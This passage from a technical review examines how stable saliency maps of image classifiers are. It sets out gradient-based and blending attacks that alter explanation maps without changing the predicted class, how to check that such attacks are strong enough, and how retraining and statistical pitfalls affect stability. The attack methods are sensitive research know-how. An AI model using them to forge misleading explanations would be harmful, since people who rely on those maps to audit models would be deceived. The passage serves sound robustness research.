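For the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients, JPEG compression lowered SSIM more than the attack did. This may be because compression can change pixels by more than 2/255 and the attack targeted the top pixels, not SSIM. The study did not test random noise of the same size as the attack, so we cannot tell how much of the drop to 0.29 the attack's search caused.

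The adversarial search found almost nothing on the transformers. AttnLRP maps for a vision transformer on retinal scans had an SSIM of 1.00 after the attack but 0.88 after contrast was reduced. These maps may be stable under tiny changes, or the attack may have been poorly suited to AttnLRP.

The tests with natural image changes have no stated rule for excluding images whose predictions changed. ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 0.91 to 0.77 under JPEG compression, so at least 14 percent of the images went from a right to a wrong prediction. For those images, the saliency maps from before and after compression may explain different classes. This problem affects the contrast results less, since accuracy barely changed.

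Repetto and colleagues also introduce a measure that tolerates small shifts. They average each map over 3 by 3 pixels and rescale it to add up to 1. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two maps, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Under attack, the simple gradient scored 0.75 and SmoothGrad 0.78, so the two methods were almost equal on this measure despite their large gap in SSIM. But unrelated maps can also score high. For example, if half the pixels in each averaged map are three times as bright as the other half, and the bright pixels are in unrelated places, the two maps score 0.91. Without scores for maps of different images, it is hard to say whether 0.75 is good.

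### Fixing the test in advance

A researcher who chooses the noise level or the filter after looking at the maps can make almost any method look stable. It is better to settle the following points first:

1. **The kind of change.** Use random noise for typical behaviour, corruptions from the intended setting for everyday use, and a search if somebody might want to manipulate the map.
2. **The budget.** State the norm and pixel scale, or the severity of each corruption. Show some changed images to people who know the subject and lower the budget if they notice a difference that matters.
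3. **The effort and the summary.** Fix the number of random copies, or the steps and restarts of the search, and decide whether to report the mean, a percentile or the maximum.
4. **The images.** Generate and save the noisy and corrupted copies before computing any maps. A search needs the maps to do its work, so fix its code and settings instead, and prepare random noise of the same size as a control.
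5. **The filter on predictions.** Discard copies whose predicted class has changed and report the share that remains. Among the rest, report separately those in which no class probability moved by more than a set limit, such as 0.05. If the maps change mainly where the probabilities do, the network's behaviour is a likely cause.
6. **The comparison between networks.** Use the same images for all of them. Bhusal and colleagues used 1,000 test images that all three of their networks classified correctly, and Elangovan and Ting kept 2,430 of 3,354 by a similar rule. Such a filter removes the mistakes that an engineer may most want to explain, so a study of debugging should require the same class rather than the correct one.
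7. **The accuracy of each network.** Report it next to the stability score, since a network's maps may become most stable only after its accuracy has collapsed to chance, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* warns.

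## Attacking a saliency map without changing the prediction

What a worst-case search can show depends on what it tries to change, how it moves through the permitted images and when it stops. Ghorbani and colleagues set out the basic design in a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. They look for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(M(x),\, M(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

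and keeps the predicted class. $D$ measures how far the map has changed. They take the absolute value of every score and divide by the total, so each map adds up to 1. An attack therefore gains nothing by making all the scores larger or smaller together.

### The search step by step

The researcher first picks one of three objectives:

- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that rank highest in the original map.
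- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by score) as far as possible from its original place.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region that the attacker chooses.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the derivative of $D$ with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative: $x^p = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla D)$.
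4. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, put it back at the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $P$ new images.
6. Among those that keep the predicted class, return the one with the largest $D$.

Step 3 uses only the signs of the gradient because an L-infinity budget caps each value separately. If $D$ were linear, the best attack would move every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps of 0.5. With a budget of 8 levels, a value can reach its limit in 16 steps, which leaves 284 to correct the direction.

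Step 6 matters because $D$ does not constrain the predicted class and can fall as well as rise during the search. The last image may have a different predicted class from the original, or a less altered map than an earlier image. If no image in the search keeps the original class, the search has no result, and a study should count such cases.

The mass-centre distance is zero at the start of the attack and has no derivative there, so the search must begin with a small random change to the image. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and steps of half a level can end on values that an 8-bit image file cannot store. The safest approach is to round the final image and then check its class and map again.

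### Results from 2019

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the saliency maps of 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network from 2016, classified correctly. They computed the maps with the simple gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the class score backwards through the network by comparing each unit's activation with its value for a reference image. They also trained their own network on CIFAR-10, which reached 73 percent accuracy.

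Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks with the random noise described earlier, which at 8 levels already lowered the top-1,000 overlap below 0.30. The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation much further, by similar amounts, without changing the predicted class or much changing the network's confidence. The paper plots these averages but doesn't give their exact values. Because the overlap under noise was already below 0.30, the attacks could lower it by at most another 0.30. The shift in the map's centre of mass separates attack from noise better. The mass-centre attack caused the largest shift and also changed the maps' appearance the most.

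Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. The targeted attack has no average score because each image needs its own target region. In one example, a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it.

Maps of CIFAR-10 images were more stable than maps of ImageNet photographs, which Ghorbani and colleagues attribute to the CIFAR-10 images having fewer pixels. The comparison is confounded, because the overlap expected by chance was 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.02 for ImageNet, and the two networks were different.

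### Why a small change can turn the gradient

The simple gradient is a list of first derivatives, so second derivatives describe how it changes. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all of them, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. Each entry gives the rate at which pixel $i$'s score changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

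A linear classifier has $H = 0$, so its map never changes. For a curved score, take two pixels and

$$S(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 20(x_1 - x_2)^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & -40 \\ -40 & 40 \end{pmatrix}$$

The simple gradient is $\big(1 + 40(x_1 - x_2),\ 1 - 40(x_1 - x_2)\big)$. For the image $(0.505, 0.495)$ it is $(1.4, 0.6)$, so the first pixel is the more important one. With a budget of 0.01 per pixel, there are four ways to use the full budget:

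| Change | Score | Map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.002 | (1.4, 0.6) |
| (+0.01, +0.01) | 1.022 | (1.4, 0.6) |
| (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.982 | (1.4, 0.6) |
| (+0.01, −0.01) | 1.018 | (2.2, −0.2) |
| (−0.01, +0.01) | 1.002 | (0.6, 1.4) |

In the last row, $H\delta = (-0.8, 0.8)$, so the two pixels trade places in the map while the score stays the same. When both pixels get brighter or darker together, the score changes the most and the map doesn't change. Attacking the map and attacking the prediction can therefore require quite different changes to the pixels.

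With two values, random noise produces the last row one time in four, but a colour photograph has 150,528 values. Suppose that the change in a map depends on a weighted sum of the changes to all the values, with weights of equal size and either sign. Most of the sum cancels if the signs of the changes are random, but if they match the signs of the weights, the sum is $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times its typical random size. Ghorbani and colleagues use this growth with the number of pixels to explain why attacks work so well.

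The derivation uses a model with a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, which cannot explain changes in the normalized map or in the ranking. Its gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so an attack multiplies every saliency score by the same factor, and dividing by the total cancels that factor. A change in the ranking needs at least two units with different weights, as in the two-pixel example. The paper's appendix treats a network with several units and shows that the input change with the largest effect on the map is generally not the one with the largest effect on the output score.

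They measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe the directions as orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 95 percent of random pairs of directions in 3,072 dimensions are within 2 degrees of a right angle. We would therefore expect a nearly right angle even if the two directions were unrelated.

### ReLU networks and the smooth substitute

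Many image networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it doesn't exist. The class score is therefore piecewise linear, and the simple gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Within a piece, the derivative of $D$ is then zero, so step 3 of the search changes nothing.

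For the network from the previous section, with $S_A = 20x_1 + 10x_2 + 190\max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$, the map at the image $(0.80, 0.495)$ is $(20, 10)$. Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 changes the map to $(20, 200)$. But the derivative of the map is zero at the starting point, so the search would stay there for all 300 steps and report an overlap of 1, which a reader could mistake for perfect stability.

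Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing ReLU during the search with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ brings the curve closer to ReLU. In the example, softplus with $\beta = 100$ makes the second pixel's score rise at a rate of about 4,500 per unit of brightness, so the search can detect that brightening this pixel changes the map. However, the smoothed network's map at the original image is about $(20, 82)$, while the ReLU network's is $(20, 10)$. The smoothed network should therefore be used only to find a direction for changing the image, and the final map and class must be computed with the original ReLU network.

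A low $\beta$ gives the search a signal farther from the kinks, but makes the smoothed network differ more from the real one. At a distance of 0.1 from the kink, the second derivative of softplus is 2.0 for $\beta = 10$ but only 0.005 for $\beta = 100$. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, which they found slightly better than using a fixed value. For DenseNet-121 they had to raise it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the smoothed network's maps did not resemble the real network's.

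*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* keeps ReLU but computes maps from the logarithm of the class probability instead of the logit. The softmax is curved, so second derivatives are no longer zero, but they reflect only that curvature and not the kinks. In the example, where the score of class B is constant, the map becomes $(1 - p_A)(20, 10)$ inside the piece. Only its length changes with $p_A$, and the paper measures only changes in direction, so the search would again have no gradient to follow. With more classes there is a gradient, though it doesn't necessarily point towards the nearest kink.

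### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski and colleagues went further than lowering the scores of some pixels. They chose an entire target map $h^t$ and changed the image until its map looked like the target. Their search minimises

$$\|M(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $g$ is the network's output for all classes and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second holds the outputs in place.

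"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports 100 attacks on each of six map methods, using VGG-16 and ImageNet images. The six included the simple gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards and divides it among the units in each layer according to their contributions. Each attack tried to reproduce the map of another, randomly chosen image. In one illustration, a photograph of a dog gets the map of a cat, and in another, the map spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

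Dombrowski and colleagues measured the similarity between the target and manipulated maps with SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. The two maps were closely similar on all three measures for every method. Results for the simple gradient were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. A high SSIM here means that the attack succeeded, whereas a high SSIM between the manipulated and original maps would mean that it failed.

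They report the SSIM scores as box plots. They divide each map by its total, so the average pixel in a 224 by 224 map has a saliency of 0.00002. If SSIM is computed with a data range of 1, the constants in its formula swamp such small values, and any two maps score close to 1. Interpreting the scores also requires the chance level, which here is the SSIM between the target and the map before the attack. The pictures are more convincing than the scores, because the attacked map of a dog contains a legible sentence, which an ordinary map would not.

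Dombrowski and colleagues set no fixed limit on how much their attack can change the image. Instead, they show afterwards that the original and altered images are very similar. Their result is therefore more a demonstration of what is possible than a measurement that could be compared across networks with the same limit on image change.

None of the predicted classes changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001, so a map can change greatly without a large change in the output. This bears on Kiourti and colleagues' objection that a map may change because the network no longer treats the two images alike. However, the network may still have reached the same output in a different way.

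Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result with geometry. All images with the same class score form a surface, and the gradient at each point stands at a right angle to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a lot while the score stays constant. For a softplus network, and gradients scaled to length 1, they prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

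Here $n$ is the scaled gradient, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface nearby, $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights.

In the two-pixel example, the surface is a parabola through all the images with a score of 1.002. Its maximum curvature is 57. The original image and the one in the last row of the table are 0.0145 apart along the parabola, so the bound on the change in the scaled gradient is 0.82. The actual change is 0.74.

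The theorem gives an upper bound on how much a map can change, but a particular map may change less. As $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound grows without limit and stops being informative. The bound is useful in practice because lowering $\beta$ tightens the limit on how much the map can change.

### Attacks on newer networks

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, reran Dombrowski and colleagues' attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, using VGG16, an old network. They compared their own method, sharing ratio decomposition, with five existing ones. It builds a map by splitting each local feature into contributions from the previous layer. After the attack, its maps had the highest SSIM and Pearson correlation with the original maps.

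Two details of the set-up weaken this result. For the attack, Kim and colleagues set all the weights that tie their map to a class to 1, which makes the map depend less on the class and leaves the attack less to change. They also used one learning rate for all methods, which can make the attack weaker for some methods than for others. Dombrowski and colleagues had tuned the rate for each method, from 0.0002 for LRP to 0.005 for Integrated Gradients.

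The third is the budget. They stop the search when the mean squared error between the images reaches 0.001, and they cap the change to each pixel value at 8 levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8 levels gives an error of only 0.00098, so the search never reaches the stopping threshold. If they measured the error after the usual ImageNet standardisation, the search stops when the typical change is about 2 levels.

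Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention weights to combine information between them. Studies disagree on whether their saliency maps are easier to attack. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) found larger changes in the maps of ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer, than in those of ResNet-18. Its attack needs no access to the network's weights or derivatives. It finds an image that the network confidently assigns to the original image's second most probable class, and selects the pixel values that matter most in that image's map. It then blends these values into the original image with a weight between 3 and 15 percent. The attack needs only one step, and ReLU doesn't hinder it because it never differentiates a map.

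With equal blending weights, the attack changed the maps much more than Gaussian noise did, though the noise also altered the images slightly less. Pesce and colleagues measure the change in a map as the total absolute difference divided by the total of the original map. By this measure, doubling every score would count as a 100 percent change, although the heatmap would look the same.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports the opposite result. With ordinary training on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the score for simple gradients under attack was 0.61 for ResNet50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16. These scores are essentially distances between maps scaled to length 1, equivalent to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees. The transformer used ReLU instead of its normal smooth activation. Both networks were trained on a small data set, while Pesce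 and colleagues used networks trained on all of ImageNet. The search was also short, with ten steps of 0.01 and a radius of 1. If 0.01 is the L2 length of a step, the search covered at most a tenth of the permitted distance.

The same study shows that the stability of maps made from attention weights depends on how concentrated the weights can become, not on the curvature of the class score. The weights in each row of an attention layer add up to 1. An attack can change little if the layer always spreads them almost evenly over the patches, but if the layer can put nearly all the weight on one patch, an attack may be able to move that weight to another.

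*Does Explainability Transfer* (2026) fits this account, although it measures sensitivity to small changes and does not attack the maps. Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, had a sensitivity of only 0.09 on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, though a handful of images produced most of the higher score. On Swin-B, another transformer, it was about as stable as Grad-CAM. These results don't support a general conclusion about the stability of maps on transformers, or of any single map method across models.

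Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked three versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Their maps show how similar each image patch is to a given word. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the IoU of the top patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on the COCO photographs and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. They also tested whether changes made for one version affect the maps of another:

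| Changes made for | IoU on ViT-L/14 | IoU on ViT-B/16 | IoU on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Changes made for ViT-B/32 worked almost equally well on ViT-B/16, while those made for ViT-L/14 had much less effect elsewhere.

It is less clear that the part of the attack aimed at the map is responsible. Babadi and Karimipour report an IoU of 0.79 with the full attack, 0.82 with that part alone, and 0.72 with only the terms for the prediction and for the margins between patches. They describe the last variant as having the least effect on the map, but its IoU is the lowest of the three. A control with random noise of the same size would help settle this.

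The chance level is also uncertain because it depends on $k$. On a grid of 49 patches, two random sets of $k$ patches have an IoU of about 0.05 if $k$ is 5, and 0.34 if $k$ is 25.

The predicted class can change even when the probabilities barely move. The largest change in probability on ImageNet was 0.004 for two of the networks, but in a separate comparison on COCO, ordinary attacks that flipped the predicted class moved the probabilities by as little as 0.0014. Confirming that an attack left the prediction unchanged therefore requires checking the predicted class itself, which the full attack preserved in the COCO comparison.

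### Is the search strong enough?

Researchers who attack predictions have often concluded that a network was robust when their search was too weak. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes how gradient masking made many defences look better than they were, because the derivative that the attack follows was close to zero, did not exist or was random. Later attacks that were adapted to each defence broke these defences.

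ReLU makes the derivative of a simple gradient map vanish, and SmoothGrad makes the derivative of its map random by drawing new noise at every step. An attack on SmoothGrad should therefore average the derivative over many noisy copies of the input, or keep the same noise throughout the search and draw fresh noise for the final score.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a simple rule for predictions, which is that a stronger attack should not lower the accuracy of a truly robust network by much. The same reasoning applies to maps and leads to these checks:

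- Take more steps. Plot the lowest score found so far against the number of steps. If it is still falling at the end, the search stopped too early. Try several step sizes as well, separately for each map method.
- Restart the search from several random points within the budget, and keep the worst result for each image. A search that starts from the original image can get stuck on a flat stretch or in a poor local optimum.
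- Use several objectives, and judge all the resulting images by the score that the study reports. The top-k attack can turn a map of $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ into $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$. This lowers the top pixel's score by a third, but the top-1 overlap is still 1.
- Test several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Every change that a budget of 4 permits is also possible with 8, so the worst score cannot truly improve as the budget grows. If the measured score does, the search failed at the larger budget.
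- Include one enormous budget. If an attack may turn the image into any other image of the same class, similarity should fall at least to the level for maps of different images. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the code.
- Transfer changes from another network, such as a copy with a different seed or one with smoother activations. If these lower the score more than the search on the network itself, that search is too weak. The borrowed changes must also keep the predicted class on the network under test.
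- Try a search without derivatives, such as the genetic algorithm of Huang and colleagues or the blending attack of Pesce and colleagues. Gradient masking doesn't affect these.

Testing larger budgets and borrowed changes would help explain, for example, the near-perfect SSIM that Repetto and colleagues measured for one transformer after an attack.

Running all the checks takes a lot of compute. Attacking SmoothGrad with 50 copies per map, 300 steps and five restarts requires 75,000 derivatives of a gradient for each image. A study can run all the checks on a random subset of its images, use a search that needs less compute on the rest, and report how much lower the scores were on the subset.

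## Setting up a retraining test

A map attack needs only one trained network. Retraining stability needs several, and the result depends on which networks and images the researcher compares. A test has seven steps:

1. Decide which sources of randomness vary between the training runs, and fix the others.
2. Train several networks.
3. Keep the networks whose accuracy is close to that of the best one.
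4. For each pair of networks, keep the images for which both predict the same class.
5. Compute both maps for that class, with the same settings.
6. Score every pair on every remaining image. For the chance level, give the second network a different image.
7. Average the scores, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling both networks and images.

### What varies between runs

Besides random initial weights, data order and dropout, training often uses random data augmentation, such as crops and flips. Some fast GPU routines also give slightly different results each time they run.

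Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave each source of nondeterminism its own seed, held all but one constant and trained 100 networks. On CIFAR-10, two networks disagreed about the class of 10.5 to 10.7 percent of the test images, whichever source varied. When every source varied at once, they disagreed on 10.7 percent. The effects are therefore not additive, and one cannot divide the total disagreement into a share for each source.

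Their explanation is that training magnifies tiny differences. They changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the training data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 10 percentage points, although both ended near 90 percent. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirm in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing one weight early in training reliably sends two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, while the same change later does not. They also found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, so a study should state whether its networks all started from the same pretrained weights.

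The evidence is mixed on which change between training runs affects saliency maps most. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) found similarly low consistency after changing the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate. It measures consistency by training a simple classifier to tell which of two networks produced a map. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the consistency is $1 - 2|a - 0.5|$, so an accuracy of 0.975 gives 0.05. For one convolutional network on handwritten digits, the consistency was 0.05 for data order, 0.06 for the seed and 0.09 for the dropout rate.

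These scores are too close to zero to rank the sources. The classifier can tell two networks' maps apart by a small difference if that difference occurs in every image. Once the classifier is almost always right, larger differences can barely lower the score.

The training data can vary too. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, removed a single training example at a time. For 3.4 percent of the test images in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, at least two of the networks disagreed about the class, compared with 6.1 percent when the initial weights varied. Changing the seed and the data together, as Gong and colleagues did, mixes the two effects.

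A test of how ordinary retraining changes a saliency map should vary everything that would vary in practice. Varying one source of variation at a time helps identify what causes a change.

### Keeping networks of similar accuracy

The accuracy filter removes failed runs, whose maps nobody would use. The networks that remain form a Rashomon set, which contains all models whose accuracy is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

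$$R_\epsilon = \{f : \mathrm{Acc}(f) \ge \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}} - \epsilon\}$$

(Here $\epsilon$ is a difference in accuracy, not an attack budget.) The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon* and, according to *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning* (2025), stands for equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favour one of them.

If failed runs are common, the filter can make the result look better than it is by hiding how often retraining produces an unusable network, so the report should give the number of excluded networks. A very small tolerance selects lucky networks rather than better ones, because small differences in test accuracy between seeds are mostly luck with particular images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two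 halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

A given tolerance also usually keeps a smaller share of a larger pool, because the best of 100 networks is usually more accurate than the best of ten. Suppose accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 86.7 percent and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in one of the CIFAR-10 pools that Apicella and colleagues trained. The best of 100 networks would then reach about 87.45 percent. A tolerance of 0.001 (0.1 points) would keep one or two networks, and a tolerance of 0.01 (1 point) would keep about 80.

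Small test sets make the filter even less reliable. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) kept networks whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best. This left 99 or 100 out of 100 networks on two data sets, but only 51 on a set of radar signals. They held out just 71 of those signals, so if they measured accuracy on these, a network that made four more mistakes than the best one would have been excluded.

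### Keeping images with the same prediction

Müller and colleagues compare two networks only on inputs for which both predict the same class. Jordan notes that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, so for networks with 86 percent accuracy, this restriction excludes about 14 percent of the images.

Requiring every network in the study to agree on an image's class is much stricter than requiring agreement only within each pair. For up to about half of the test images, Apicella and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks did not all predict the same class. Filtering separately for each pair keeps more images, but each pair's score then comes from a slightly different set of images.

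The filter can make maps look more stable than they are, because the images it removes probably have the least stable maps. Black and colleagues combined networks into groups that abstain when the vote is too close. Abstaining made the remaining maps more similar, especially on a credit data set where the groups abstained often. If the top-k overlap is 0.40 on the 86 percent of images that remain and 0.20 on the others, with both maps computed for the true class, the overlap for all images is 0.37. Reporting the overlap with and without the filter, along with the share of images removed, shows how much the filter changes the result.

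Even complete agreement on the predicted classes is weak evidence that the saliency maps agree. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Their construction works for any classifier with two classes and any unrelated smooth function $g$ with values between $-1$ and 1. The new score is $g + 2$ wherever the classifier predicts the first class and $g - 2$ wherever it predicts the second, so its sign reproduces every label. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new classifier has the gradient of $g$ except in a thin band along the class boundary, where the proof smooths out the jump in the score.

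### Noise from the map method

Some saliency methods are random, and the variation this causes can be mistaken for a difference between networks. To separate the two, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use one seed for training and another for the explanation method, and vary one while holding the other fixed. In one example, two runs of SHAP on the same credit model and applicant shared none of their top three features.

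One can compute two SmoothGrad maps from the same network with different noise. If these share 70 percent of their top pixels, and maps from two different networks share 65 percent, the difference between the networks' maps is mostly due to the method's own noise. Müller and colleagues checked this before comparing networks and settled on 100 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 200 steps for Integrated Gradients. The number needed for a stable explanation differed between networks, by up to a factor of twelve for some methods, so checking a single network is not enough.

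*AtomEx* (2026) is a good example of the chance-level control. It trains a small, readable model to imitate a vision transformer, and this small model divides the important part of an image into groups of pixels. To test whether three seeds gave the same groups, the study matched the groups of two seeds by the pixels they share. For beagles, 73 percent of the pixels that both seeds marked as important were in matched groups, compared with 29 percent when the second seed received a different image. For school buses, the shares were 87 and 35 percent. However, this measure leaves out the pixels that only one seed marked, where the seeds disagree most, so it overstates the agreement between seeds, much as the filter on predictions does.

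### One source at a time: a full example

Apicella and colleagues used three tabular data sets and two image data sets. They trained small fully connected networks on the tabular data and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on the images. Within each pool of 100 networks, they varied the initial weights, the data order, the dropout masks or all three, using seeds 1 to 100 for whatever varied and seed 0 for the rest. They trained a pool for each combination of data set, choice of what to vary and batch size. With four batch sizes, this made 80 pools and 8,000 networks.

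They then selected Rashomon sets at ten tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03 and measured top-k overlap within each set, with $k$ from 5 to 25 percent. They made the maps with the simple gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

On the tabular data, saliency maps generally overlapped least when the networks had different initial weights, and varying initial weights, data order and dropout together gave similar results. Maps were more similar when the networks differed only in data order or dropout. On the images, the source of variation made much less difference. The pattern was similar for all four methods.

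Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic features from any starting point, but note that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the data. Training instability is another possible explanation. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable in shallower networks, and cite earlier work in which lower learning rates also made it more stable. The networks for the tables had only two hidden layers and a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for ResNet-20. If their training was stable, runs with the same initial weights would have stayed close despite a different data order. In ResNet-20, any small difference could have grown until its source no longer mattered. Training the small networks with a higher learning rate would test this explanation.

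A data-order pool is limited because all its networks start from the same initial weights, those of seed 0. Other initial weights might give a higher or lower overlap, and one pool is not enough to measure the difference. Repeating the pool with several sets of initial weights, each fixed within its pool, would be better than adding more networks to one pool.

The size of the Rashomon set, the set of similarly accurate networks, did not predict how similar the maps were. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights gave the smallest Rashomon sets and the least similar maps, while varying the data order or dropout gave larger sets with more similar maps. On the images, raising the accuracy tolerance admitted many more networks but hardly changed the overlap between maps. This suggests that the accuracy filter did little to inflate the overlap on the images.

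The size of the set mainly reflects how widely accuracy varies. If 100 networks all reach 93 percent accuracy, they all belong to the set, even if they rely on different pixels.

### Do larger images make chance agreement more likely?

Apicella and colleagues give another possible reason for the weaker differences on images. The top 10 percent of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 features, which they say makes incidental agreement likelier than on tables, where the top 10 percent is only a handful. But the chance level is $k/d$, which is 0.10 for the top 10 percent of any number of features. The table shows the chance level for each data set and how much the overlap varies between unrelated pairs of maps. (ISOLET contains recordings of spoken letters, and Waveform contains artificial signals.)

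| Data | Features | Top 10 percent | Chance level | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 21 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.202 |
| Digits, 8 by 8 pixels | 64 | 6 | 0.094 | 0.114 |
| ISOLET | 617 | 62 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 78 | 0.099 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 307 | 0.100 | 0.016 |

A high overlap by chance is much more likely with few features. On Waveform, 19 percent of unrelated pairs share at least one of their two top features, which gives an overlap of 0.5 or more. On CIFAR-10, even an overlap of 0.2 would be six standard deviations above chance. Unrelated pairs do share more features on average on CIFAR-10, about 31 compared with 0.2 on Waveform, but dividing by $k$ removes this difference.

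Centre bias and sharp edges may cause more incidental agreement between two networks' maps of a photograph than $k/d$ predicts, but this effect is unrelated to the number 307.

### Ten pairs are not ten independent results

Five networks give $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ pairs, but each network belongs to four of them. Hwang and colleagues, who also compare five runs, warn that such pairs are not independent.

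Suppose any two of networks A, B, C and D share half of their top pixels, and network E shares only a fifth with each of them. Six pairs score 0.5 and four score 0.2, so the mean is 0.38. Treating the ten scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.049 and a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.48. But the four low scores all involve E, so they aren't independent. Training only A to D would have given a mean of 0.50, which is outside the interval.

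Treating all 10,000 scores from 1,000 images as independent is far worse. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, doing so shrinks the interval to between 0.375 and 0.385.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compares language models in pairs, gives a formula for the problem. Write the score of networks $i$ and $j$ as

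$$x_{ij} = \mu + g_i + g_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $g_i$ is how far network $i$ raises or lowers all its scores, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. If these effects are independent with variances $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the mean over all pairs of $M$ networks has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

Adding pairs shrinks only the second term, and shrinking the first requires more networks. The following table assumes that $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$ are both 0.05. The last column gives how often a 95 percent confidence interval contains the true mean when it is calculated as if the pairs were independent.

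| Networks | Pairs | Correct standard error | If pairs were independent | Contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 74% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 56% |
| 20 | 190 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 41% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 19% |

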